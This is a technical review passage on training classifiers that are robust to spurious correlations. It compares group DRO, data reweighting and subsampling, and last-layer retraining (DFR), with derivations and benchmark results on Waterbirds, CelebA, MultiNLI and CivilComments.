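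| Parameter value | Loss on $z_1$ | Loss on $z_2$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $\theta^*$, between the others | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

At $\theta^*$, the weighted loss is 0.6 for any weights that sum to 1. At $\theta_1$, it equals the weight on $z_2$, and at $\theta_2$ it equals the weight on $z_1$. One of these weights is always 0.5 or less, so either $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$ always has a lower weighted loss than $\theta^*$. This example is impossible with convex losses. The two losses sum to 1 at both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, so if they were convex, their sum could be at most 1 anywhere in between, but at $\theta^*$ it is 1.2.

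The example proves that fixed weights can fail, but not how often they fail in real networks. Weighting groups by the inverse of their size came within six points of group DRO on both image benchmarks, but scored only 64.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 77.7% for group DRO.

### When the group labels are wrong

Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO with groups that did not match the real shortcut. In CelebA, they replaced gender with wearing lipstick, a related attribute, and added four attributes that were not shortcuts: glasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. These five attributes and hair color defined 64 groups. Group DRO with strong weight decay then had a WGA of 78.9% over the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM.

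This result is encouraging, but lipstick is a good proxy for gender in celebrity portraits, so the result provides little evidence about shortcuts that don't correlate with any listed attribute.

Individual group labels can also be wrong. The embedding-regularization paper includes a test of group DRO with group labels guessed by an algorithm. The test used ColorMNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which color is the shortcut. Average test accuracy was 68.2% when more than 95% of the guesses were right and 54.6% when about 70% were right, though results varied by six or seven points between runs.

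*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) represents uncertainty in the group labels by giving each example a probability of belonging to each group, rather than assigning it to a single one. An ambiguous example can then contribute to the loss of several groups.

Another way to handle wrong group labels needs only a limit on the error rate. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) assumes that at most a fraction $\gamma_j$ of the true members of group $j$ have the wrong group label. The true group's distribution is then within a total variation distance of $\gamma_j$ of the labelled group's, meaning that the probabilities of any event under the two differ by at most $\gamma_j$. A model that meets a requirement on every distribution within that distance also meets it on the true group. The method was designed for fairness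 constraints, which set a limit for each group, rather than for minimizing the worst group's loss. It also requires a credible value for $\gamma_j$.

### When a group's class labels are noisy

Group DRO trains more on groups with high loss, but a group's loss may be high because many of its class labels are wrong. Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, constructed such a case with three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, and flipped 20% of the labels in the first. No classifier can bring the expected logistic loss on labels this noisy below about 0.50, whereas the loss on the clean groups can approach zero. In their experiment, group DRO ended up training only on the noisy group.

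They propose common gradient descent (CGD), which favors groups whose training also helps the others. If $g_i$ is the gradient of group $i$'s loss $\ell_i$, the weight $\alpha_i$ changes by

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_i \exp\left(\eta \sum_j \sqrt{\ell_i \ell_j}\,\cos(g_i, g_j)\right)}{\sum_s \alpha_s \exp\left(\eta \sum_j \sqrt{\ell_s \ell_j}\,\cos(g_s, g_j)\right)}$$

The cosine is close to 1 when a step that lowers one group's loss also lowers the other's, and negative when the step raises the other's. If the gradients of different groups are perpendicular, only the $j = i$ term remains, which is the group's own loss, and the rule becomes the group DRO update.

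In the noisy example, CGD lowered the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25. Its worst-group accuracy was also higher than group DRO's on Waterbirds (88.9% against 85.0%) and CelebA (90.0% against 86.1%), and the two were level on MultiNLI. However, Sagawa and colleagues' tuned group DRO model reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, so part of CGD's advantage there may come from a weak group DRO baseline.

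Piratla and colleagues also found that group DRO did worse than ERM on four of five evaluations from the *WILDS* suite. On the fifth, CivilComments, it beat ERM by 14 points. None of the four deficits was much larger than the spread between runs, and the groups in those tasks were hospitals, countries or regions rather than combinations of a label and a shortcut. These results are weak evidence that group DRO does harm, but they suggest that it helps little when a shortcut is not the main problem.

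In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) corrected the labels of three land species that the Waterbirds dataset labels as waterbirds: the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. Group DRO scored 94.1% on the corrected data, compared with a published 90.6% on the original.

### Shifts inside a group

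Group DRO guards against changes in the proportions of groups, but a small training group may not represent its own population well. Jo and colleagues tested this by changing the rarest group between training and testing. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, in the training set and all seabirds in the test set. In CelebA, none of the blond men wore glasses in the training set, but all did in the test set. In ColorMNIST, they rotated the test images of one rare group by 90 degrees.

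Their method extends the uncertainty set (they call it an ambiguity set) to two levels. The group proportions can still take any values, but each group's distribution $P_g$ can now also change to a nearby distribution $Q_g$:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \left\{ \sum_{g} \beta_g Q_g \;:\; \beta_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g \beta_g = 1,\; W_\infty(Q_g, P_g) \le \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The distance $W_\infty$ is, roughly, the furthest that any example has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Jo and colleagues measure it in the representation that feeds the network's final layer, and they keep each example's label fixed. Many other distances only allow the existing training examples to be reweighted, but this one allows examples that are not in the data. Examples in smaller groups can move further, with waterbirds on land allowed to move about eight times as far as landbirds on land.

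Training adds one step to group DRO. Before each update, the algorithm moves each example's representation in the direction that raises its loss most, and pulls it back if it exceeds the permitted distance. It then uses the loss there to update the group weights and the network. This minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, because some of the new positions may not correspond to any real image.

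| Benchmark | Group DRO, WGA | Hierarchical method, WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, shifted | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA, shifted | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| ColorMNIST, shifted | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds, original | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| CelebA, original | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| ColorMNIST, original | 73.1% | 73.6% |

Group DRO's score fell by almost 30 points under the shift in CelebA, and the new method recovered less than half of that loss. CelebA has few blond men with glasses, so that test group is small and both scores are uncertain. On the original benchmarks, the two methods score nearly the same.

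The radius $\epsilon$ is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how a group will change. Jo and colleagues arrange each group's training examples along a line by similarity, hold out the 20% at one end and then the 20% at the other, and choose the radius with the best accuracy on the rare group. This avoids using the shifted test data but assumes that future changes will resemble the variation in the training set. A version with one radius for all the data and no group weights did much worse at every radius they tried, so both levels of the method matter.

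### Regularizing the embedding

The methods so far influence the network only through its loss on the examples. The embedding-regularization paper, from November 2025, adds a penalty on the network's representation. Its method, SCER, starts from each group's average embedding, where an embedding is the vector that the network passes to its final layer.

Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water shows how the background alone changes the embedding. Averaging such differences over the classes gives a spurious direction, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$. Comparing waterbirds with landbirds on the same background, and averaging over backgrounds, gives a core direction, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. SCER then adds two terms to the group DRO loss:

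$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{group DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}$ measures how strongly the final layer's weights respond to the spurious direction, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$ does the same for the core direction. Training lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}$ and raises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$.

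The motivation is a formula for the worst group's error in a simplified setting. If $\beta$ is the weight vector of a two-class linear classifier, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the embeddings within a group and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, then in the usual case, where the rare groups do worst,

$$\text{worst-group error} = \Phi\left(\frac{\beta^\top \Delta_{\text{spur}} - \beta^\top \Delta_{\text{core}}}{2\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}}\right)$$

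For example, if the core response is 4 and the spurious response is 2, both in units of $\sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}$, the error is $\Phi(-1)$, or about 16%. Without the spurious response, it would be $\Phi(-2)$, or about 2%.

The formula assumes that every group's embeddings are normally distributed with the same covariance, and that the rare groups are almost absent from training. It also uses signed differences between group averages, while SCER's training loss uses absolute differences and averages the response over all classes. The formula therefore explains the idea behind the loss but does not guarantee that it will work.

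In the paper's main comparison, SCER's worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds was 91.2%, 12.6 points above group DRO, but that baseline was weak. Compared with published results for group DRO with early stopping, SCER led by 1.0 point on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA (about two photographs), 2.5 on the merged version of CivilComments and 4.4 on MultiNLI. But SCER's 77.9% on MultiNLI is almost the same as the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for early-stopped group DRO in 2019.

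SCER's advantage is clearer when there are very few rare examples. On a version of ColorMNIST in which color matched the label in 99% of training images, its WGA was 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for group DRO. When one of the four groups was missing from training, SCER scored 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%. Group DRO can't put more weight on the loss of a group with no examples, but SCER can still estimate both directions from the other three groups. SCER also lost less accuracy with the wrong group labels described above, falling from 72.6% to 65.1%, while group DRO fell from 68.2% to 54.6%. All of these tests used ColorMNIST, where color is the only shortcut and is easy to isolate, and the paper has no comparable test on natural photographs or text.

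## Balancing the data: reweighting, upsampling and discarding

Group DRO adjusts its group weights throughout training. A simpler approach is to fix the balance in advance, so that every class or every group has equal influence. Researchers do this by weighting the loss, sampling rare examples more often, or discarding examples from the larger groups. In large networks, these methods can produce very different models.

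### Weighting, sampling and subsampling

Loss weighting multiplies the loss of each training example by a fixed weight $w_i$:

$$\hat{\theta}_{w} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

With $K$ classes and $m$ groups, the weights that balance the data are

$$w_i^{\text{class}} = \frac{n}{K\, n_{y_i}}, \qquad w_i^{\text{group}} = \frac{n}{m\, n_{g_i}}$$

Here $n_{y_i}$ and $n_{g_i}$ are the sizes of example $i$'s class and group. The group weights make the training objective an unweighted average of the group losses. In Waterbirds, they give each waterbird on land a weight of 21.4 and each landbird on land 0.34, a ratio of 62 to 1. The class weights are much closer together, at 2.15 for waterbirds and 0.65 for landbirds.

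Balanced sampling, or upsampling, picks a class or group with equal probability and then draws a random example from it, so each draw selects example $i$ with probability $1/(K n_{y_i})$ when balancing classes or $1/(m n_{g_i})$ when balancing groups. The expected gradient is proportional to that of loss weighting, but rare examples are drawn more often instead of being given more weight. Idrissi and colleagues call this method reweighting, although it leaves the loss unchanged.

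Subsampling randomly discards examples until every class or group is the size of the smallest one, then trains by ERM on the rest. This keeps $K \min_y n_y$ examples when balancing $K$ classes, or $m \min_g n_g$ when balancing $m$ groups.

| Benchmark | All training examples | Kept by class subsampling | Kept by group subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 2,226 (46.4%) | 224 (4.7%) |
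| CelebA | 162,770 | 48,534 (29.8%) | 5,548 (3.4%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 205,866 (99.9%) | 9,126 (4.4%) |
| CivilComments (merged version) | 269,038 | 61,030 (22.7%) | 50,924 (18.9%) |

Class balancing needs no group labels, but it can leave the shortcut intact. In Waterbirds, the background-only rule is right for 95.0% of each class, so class balancing leaves its accuracy at 95.0%. In CelebA, class balancing makes gender more useful for predicting hair color. On the original data, gender alone does no better than a constant guess. On class-balanced data, guessing "blond" for women and "not blond" for men is right 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. But class balancing also raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, so their errors contribute more to the training loss.

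### Why the effect of weights fades

Importance weights correct for a difference between the training data and the target data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a network to tell cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other, for 1,000 passes through the data. The weights affected predictions early in training, but by the end they had no clear relation to the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs.

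On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in random seed. This comparison somewhat understates the influence of the weights, because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine seeds. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats several of these experiments and reaches the same conclusion.

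The cause is easiest to see in a linear classifier with labels of +1 and −1 that separates its training data perfectly. Its parameters can be written as $\theta = Ru$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $R$ grows during training. The margin of example $i$ is $\gamma_i = y_i\langle u, x_i\rangle$. When $R$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-R\gamma_i}$, so the example's weighted loss is about

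$$w_i\, e^{-R\gamma_i} = e^{-R\left(\gamma_i - \frac{\log w_i}{R}\right)}$$

A weight thus has the same effect as reducing the margin by $(\log w_i)/R$. The 62-to-1 ratio in Waterbirds is worth a margin of 0.41 when $R$ is 10, but only 0.004 when $R$ is 1,000. In the limit, only the smallest margins matter, and the direction converges to the maximum-margin solution:

$$u^* = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1} \min_i \; y_i\langle u, x_i\rangle$$

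The formula contains no weights, so ERM and every fixed positive weighting converge to the same $u^*$. Zhai and colleagues extend this to group DRO, provided that each weight converges to a positive value and the inputs are linearly independent. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal theory of Byrd and Lipton's observation and extends it to weights that the model learns.

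Discarding an example differs from giving it a small weight, because the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, define $u^*$, and removing one can change it. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing part of one class clearly changed the network's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change.

Weights keep some influence if weight decay or early stopping keeps $R$ from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored part of the effect, whereas dropout, which does not penalize large parameters, did not. They objected that the effect of a class weight then depends on the strength of the weight decay, which has nothing to do with the class proportions. Fine-tuning often stops early anyway, typically after three or four passes, whereas their language model needed more than 100 before its predictions settled under the more extreme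 weights.

Changing the loss is another option. Zhai and colleagues point to a loss that falls like a power of the margin instead of exponentially. The weighted loss is then about

$$w_i (R\gamma_i)^{-\alpha} = \left(R\, w_i^{-1/\alpha}\gamma_i\right)^{-\alpha}$$

so the weight rescales the margin by a factor that does not depend on $R$.

### Why discarding can remove the shortcut

The maximum-margin solution need not use the shortcut, but it often does. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain why in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. Their linear model has a noisy core feature, a much less noisy spurious feature, and many noise features that let it memorize individual examples. The maximum-margin solution has the same direction as the shortest parameter vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and each memorized example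 makes that vector longer.

A model that relies on the spurious feature only has to memorize the $n_{\min}$ minority examples. A model that relies on the core feature has to memorize some fraction of all $n$ examples, because the core feature is noisy. With positive constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, and $\sigma^2$ for the size of the noise features, the squared lengths satisfy

$$\|\theta_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le c_1 + \frac{c_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|\theta_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge \frac{c_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

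The first bound holds for the best model of its kind. If $n_{\min}$ is a tiny fraction of $n$, the shortcut gives the shorter vector. Reweighting changes neither $n_{\min}$ nor $n$, but group subsampling reduces $n$ to $2n_{\min}$, which removes most of the shortcut's advantage. The full theorem requires the majority groups to make up at least 99.95% of the data, though simulations showed the same pattern at 90%.

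The 2020 experiments on CelebA fit this account. With group weights, the smallest network could not fit all its training data and had a WGA of 74.4%. Larger networks fitted all of it, but their WGA was below 40%. With group subsampling, larger networks had a higher WGA than smaller ones. Sagawa and colleagues reached a WGA of 84.9% using 3.4% of the data, with an average accuracy of 88.9%, about the same as the small weighted network's 88.7%.

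*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation that does not depend on memorization. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two closest examples of opposite classes. A larger sample tends to contain more extreme values, so the larger class pushes the boundary towards the smaller one.

For example, suppose two well-separated classes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and one has 10,000 examples while the other has 100. Their most extreme examples lie on average 3.85 and 2.51 from their class centers, which shifts the boundary by 0.67. Cutting the larger class to 100 examples reduces the average shift to zero. If both classes were uniform over an interval of length 1, the shift with all the data would be only about 0.005, and discarding data would not help.

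For groups, Chaudhuri and colleagues place the center of each group at $y\mu + a\psi$, where $y$ is the label, $a$ the spurious attribute (both +1 or −1), $\mu$ the core direction and $\psi$ the spurious direction. Let $X(k)$ be the typical distance that a sample of $k$ examples reaches from its center in any direction. With $p$ examples in each majority group and $m$ in each minority group, ERM converges to a solution that uses the spurious feature if, apart from small correction terms,

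$$X(p) - X(m) \ge 2\|\psi\|$$

The centers of a class's two groups are $2\|\psi\|$ apart, so the condition means that the majority group's cloud of points covers the minority group's, and the minority examples do not affect the boundary. Subsampling makes the clouds the same size and lowers worst-group error with high probability. If $X(p) - X(m)$ instead becomes negligible compared with $2\|\psi\|$ as both samples grow, ERM converges to the core feature without subsampling.

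The tails of the distribution determine which case applies. The first can occur with Gumbel-type distributions, such as the normal and exponential, whose maximum keeps rising as the sample grows. The second applies to uniform distributions, which are of the Weibull type and so have a finite maximum. The theorems do not cover the Fréchet type, which includes heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto, although the paper's abstract describes the result as being about heavy tails.

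Chaudhuri and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to four features extracted from trained networks. Subsampling raised WGA from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. A linear classifier with four features has little capacity to memorize thousands of examples, so memorization at that stage probably doesn't fully explain the gains. The baseline was unweighted ERM, so the experiment shows that balancing the data helps but doesn't show that discarding examples is better than reweighting them.

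### What discarding costs

Discarding more than 95% of a dataset seems wasteful, but the discarded examples may contain little of what the model lacks. For imbalanced classes, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved a lower bound on how far any method's error must exceed the best achievable error in the worst case:

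$$\text{excess error} \ge \frac{1}{600\, n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

Here $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller class. The bound does not depend on the size of the larger class, because a learner that knew one class perfectly would still be unsure where the other is more likely. Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. A simple classifier trained on subsampled data achieves the same rate, so no method can improve on subsampling by more than a constant factor in the worst case. That worst case is over a broad set of problems with smooth distributions, so a particular dataset may be easier. Chatterji and colleagues found a similar limit for groups whose inputs barely overlap.

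Full balance can also be too much when data are scarce, since the model then depends heavily on a few examples. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, worked out the trade-off for a linear regression with $d$ features, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and two groups that differ only in their intercepts, which are $\Delta$ apart. If the smaller group makes up a share $q$ of the $n$ training examples and a share $t$ of the test data, its best share of the total weight is approximately

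$$p^* = \frac{t + \eta q}{1+\eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{d+1}{n} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2\, q(1-q)}$$

In an example with 10 features, a noise variance of 1 and intercepts that differ by 1, one group makes up 5% of the training data and half of the test data. That group's best share of the weight is 26% with 200 training examples, 42% with 1,000 and 49% with 10,000. These shares minimize the average test loss, not the worst group's loss. Still, when Holstege and colleagues optimized the weights for last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy generally improved too, and the benefit was larger when the minority groups were small.

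### Seven methods on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues compared balancing with more complex methods, giving each the same 50-configuration search as ERM. They used the language model BERT for the text benchmarks. The table gives mean test WGA over five runs. Its last column shows how far the average fell when they considered only weakly regularized models (a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping).

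| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Loss with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 9.9 points |
| Class subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 8.5 points |
| Class reweighting (balanced sampling) | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 6.5 points |
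| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 1.5 points |
| Group reweighting (balanced sampling) | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 12 points |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 points |

Group subsampling, group reweighting and group DRO all use group labels in training, and they differ significantly only on MultiNLI. Group DRO leads the three overall only because of that dataset. Without it, group subsampling averages 82.2%, and the other two both average 81.3%.

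Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI because only about 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation word. Group balancing raises those pairs to half of the training signal because they make up three of the six groups. Subsampling also discards almost 96% of the data, even though the models need varied examples to learn the rest of the task. Group DRO can give little weight to a group that is rare but easy, such as contradictions with a negation word. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

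The results with weak regularization match the theory well. Group reweighting falls to about 66%, close to ERM's 64%, while group subsampling stays at about 77%. But class subsampling loses 8.5 points, so discarding data does not guarantee stability if the groups remain unbalanced.

Early stopping also makes balanced sampling resemble subsampling. On Waterbirds, the best group-reweighted model stopped after about three passes through the data. By then, the sampler had drawn each waterbird on land about 64 times on average but had left about 36% of the landbirds on land unused.

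Group subsampling had the shortest training passes, with a median of 5 minutes compared with 39 for group DRO. The saving in total training time can be smaller, because the best group-subsampled model on Waterbirds needed about 175 passes, while the best group DRO model needed six.

### When class balancing lowers worst-group accuracy

LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing without early stopping, using larger image networks and BERT. On CelebA and CivilComments, WGA collapsed as training continued, with both loss weighting and balanced sampling, until it was no better than without balancing. They believe that the models overfit the small group within the smaller class, such as blond men, because its examples are repeated so often or weighted so heavily. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse.

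Class subsampling lowered WGA on Waterbirds, where landbirds on water are a small group within the larger class. Discarding landbirds until they match the waterbirds in number leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Subsampling helped on CelebA because it keeps all 1,387 blond men and discards only people who are not blond.

These results partly conflict with the earlier ones. Idrissi and colleagues advise against class subsampling because it may discard most of the worst group. This can happen to landbirds on water, but not to blond men or to toxic comments that mention no identity, because subsampling removes examples only from the larger class and both of these groups are in the smaller one. Lost worst-group data therefore does not readily explain the 51.2% on CivilComments. The two papers used different training lengths and tuning, which may account for some of the disagreement.

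LaBonte and colleagues propose mixture balancing, which combines subsampling with balanced sampling:

1. Discard random examples from the larger classes until they reach a chosen ratio to the smallest class, such as 2 to 1.
2. Train on the remaining data, drawing every class with equal probability.

A ratio of 1 to 1 is ordinary class subsampling, and keeping the original ratio is ordinary balanced sampling. At 2 to 1, 2,226 landbirds remain in Waterbirds, about 111 of them on water, and training repeats each waterbird less often than under full balanced sampling. This ratio gave the best WGA on Waterbirds, 81.1%, and 3 to 1 gave the best on CivilComments, 77.6%. On CelebA, plain subsampling was best, at 74.1%. Adjusting the sampling probabilities to a similar ratio without discarding any data worked less well.

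*Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) reports the same failures and remedy. Zhang also co-authored the 2024 paper, so the thesis is not independent confirmation.

Even with balanced classes, the groups differ in the network's representation. LaBonte and colleagues measured how widely each group's features spread along their main direction of variation. Within each class, the minority group nearly always had the larger spread. The class with the largest difference in spread usually also had the largest accuracy gap, but this correlation does not establish a cause.

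### Choosing among the variants

If every training example has a group label, group subsampling is a good first choice. It depends least on weight decay and the stopping point, and it is quick to try because its passes are short. It is worth repeating with several random subsets, since the result depends on which examples are kept. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) finds that group subsampling and group weighting reach similar worst-group accuracy, but that subsampling varies more between runs, especially when group labels are wrong. Label errors lower the accuracy of both methods by similar amounts, so switching between them does not recover the lost accuracy.

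Group DRO is the better candidate when the shortcut affects only a small part of the data, as in MultiNLI, or when subsampling leaves too few examples to learn the task. Group weighting and balanced sampling also keep all the data, but they need strong weight decay or early stopping. Neither has a clear advantage over the other, since LaBonte and colleagues found that the class-balanced versions of the two methods behaved similarly during training.

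A newer alternative is to weight examples individually. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a method that needs group labels only for validation data. It gives fairly high weights to majority-group images with ambiguous backgrounds, whereas group weighting would give those images the same weight as the rest of their group. Among methods with the same access to labels, it has the highest reported WGA on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not on CivilComments.

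If only class labels are available, the choice depends on which class probably contains the rare group. Class subsampling suits datasets like CelebA, where the rare group is in the smaller class. If the larger class may also contain a rare group, as in Waterbirds, mixture balancing is safer because it discards less of that class. LaBonte and colleagues caution in a poster that class balancing raises WGA less than more targeted methods do.

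## Retraining only the last layer on a small group-labelled set

Last-layer retraining needs group labels only on a smaller held-out set, whereas group DRO and group balancing need them on every training example. It uses the held-out set to retrain the last layer of a network already trained with ERM. This can work only if the network has already learned to represent the core feature, so that the main fault is in how the last layer weights its inputs.

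### The DFR procedure

ResNet-50 turns each image into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, and its last layer computes a weighted sum of them for each class. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, replaces that layer in five steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels or early stopping.
2. Freeze the network, compute the embedding $z_i$ of every held-out example, and rescale each feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
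3. Keep every held-out example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Discard the old last layer and fit a logistic regression to this balanced subset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new draws and average the ten sets of weights.

With two classes labelled +1 and −1, step 4 solves

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \|w\|_1 + C \sum_{i} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w^\top z_i + b)}\right)$$

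The penalty $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and it sets many of them to exactly zero. This helps because a balanced subset of the Waterbirds validation set has only 4 × 133 = 532 images for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Averaging several fits also helps when the smallest group is tiny. On CelebA, WGA was about 85% with a single fit and 88.6% with the average of three.

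The constant $C$ is the only hyperparameter. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the validation data, pick the $C$ with the best WGA on the other half, and then refit on all of the validation data. The group DRO column below contains published results. CivilComments is the version with 16 groups.

| Benchmark | Held-out examples with group labels | ERM, WGA | DFR, WGA | Group DRO, WGA | ERM, average | DFR, average |
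|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,199 | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 19,867 | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82,462 | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 45,180 | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR stays within about three points of group DRO on every benchmark, and on CelebA the difference amounts to one photograph. It uses between 12% and 40% as many group labels as labelling the training set would require. That is still a lot of labels for MultiNLI, though a word search can supply them. Most competing methods use the same validation labels to choose hyperparameters, and Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such labels should also train on them. DFR loses four to five points of average accuracy on three of the four benchmarks.

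DFR needs little computation because the network processes each image only once. Once the embeddings were stored, fitting a last layer to 1.2 million images took minutes on a single GPU, whereas tuning group DRO means retraining the whole network for every setting. DFR also depends less on how well the original network was tuned. Across eight ERM configurations on Waterbirds, WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% for ERM but only from 88.0% to 93.1% for DFR.

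Retraining works best on examples the network has not seen. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced subset from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy dropped to 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. The network has fitted its training examples, so the embeddings of training examples from rare groups no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group.

### What the frozen features contain

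The test with grey backgrounds showed that an ERM model can recognize birds well when the background is removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the model's score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A linear layer can therefore reduce the influence of the background without losing information about the bird.

In a harder test, they removed the minority groups from ERM training and used those examples only to refit the last layer. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. The networks had learned usable features for the core task without seeing any example that contradicted the shortcut.

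However, some of those features come from pretraining. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, reached 88.7% on Waterbirds after DFR, without any ERM training on Waterbirds. When the network started from random weights instead, DFR reached only 53.9%. But on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, DFR reached 73.1% with ImageNet features alone and 85.0% without pretraining. The Waterbirds result is therefore weak evidence of what ERM learns from a dataset as large as CelebA.

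High accuracy after retraining can also overstate what ERM has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues joined a handwritten digit, the shortcut, to a harder image that determined the label. When the digit matched the label in every training example, ERM had a WGA of 0%, yet retraining could often recover the harder feature. As a control, they trained networks on the digits alone and refitted the last layer on the joined images. The control did about as well for two of the three kinds of harder image, so general-purpose features could account for the recovery there. When the correlation between digit and label was 95% or 99%, networks trained on the joined images beat the control for all three kinds.

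A follow-up study, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), used DFR to compare the features that different training methods produce. Kirichenko and colleagues summarize it as finding that ERM's features were highly competitive with group DRO's. If so, much of group DRO's advantage over ERM lies in the last layer, and retraining that layer can achieve it with less computation.

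### Balancing by class and selecting by disagreement

DFR still needs group labels on its held-out set. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, replaced group balancing with class balancing, drawing held-out examples so that each class appears equally often. They retrained on half of the validation set and used the merged version of CivilComments, so their CivilComments results are not comparable with those above.

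| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM on all the data | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Retraining without balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Class-balanced retraining | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF, random selection | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, selection by disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
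| DFR, their version | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Class-balanced retraining reaches 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy on average, compared with 76% without balancing. But on Waterbirds it is practically the same method as DFR, because balancing the classes of the official validation set also balances its groups. CelebA and CivilComments are better tests, and class balancing nearly matches DFR on CivilComments but not on CelebA.

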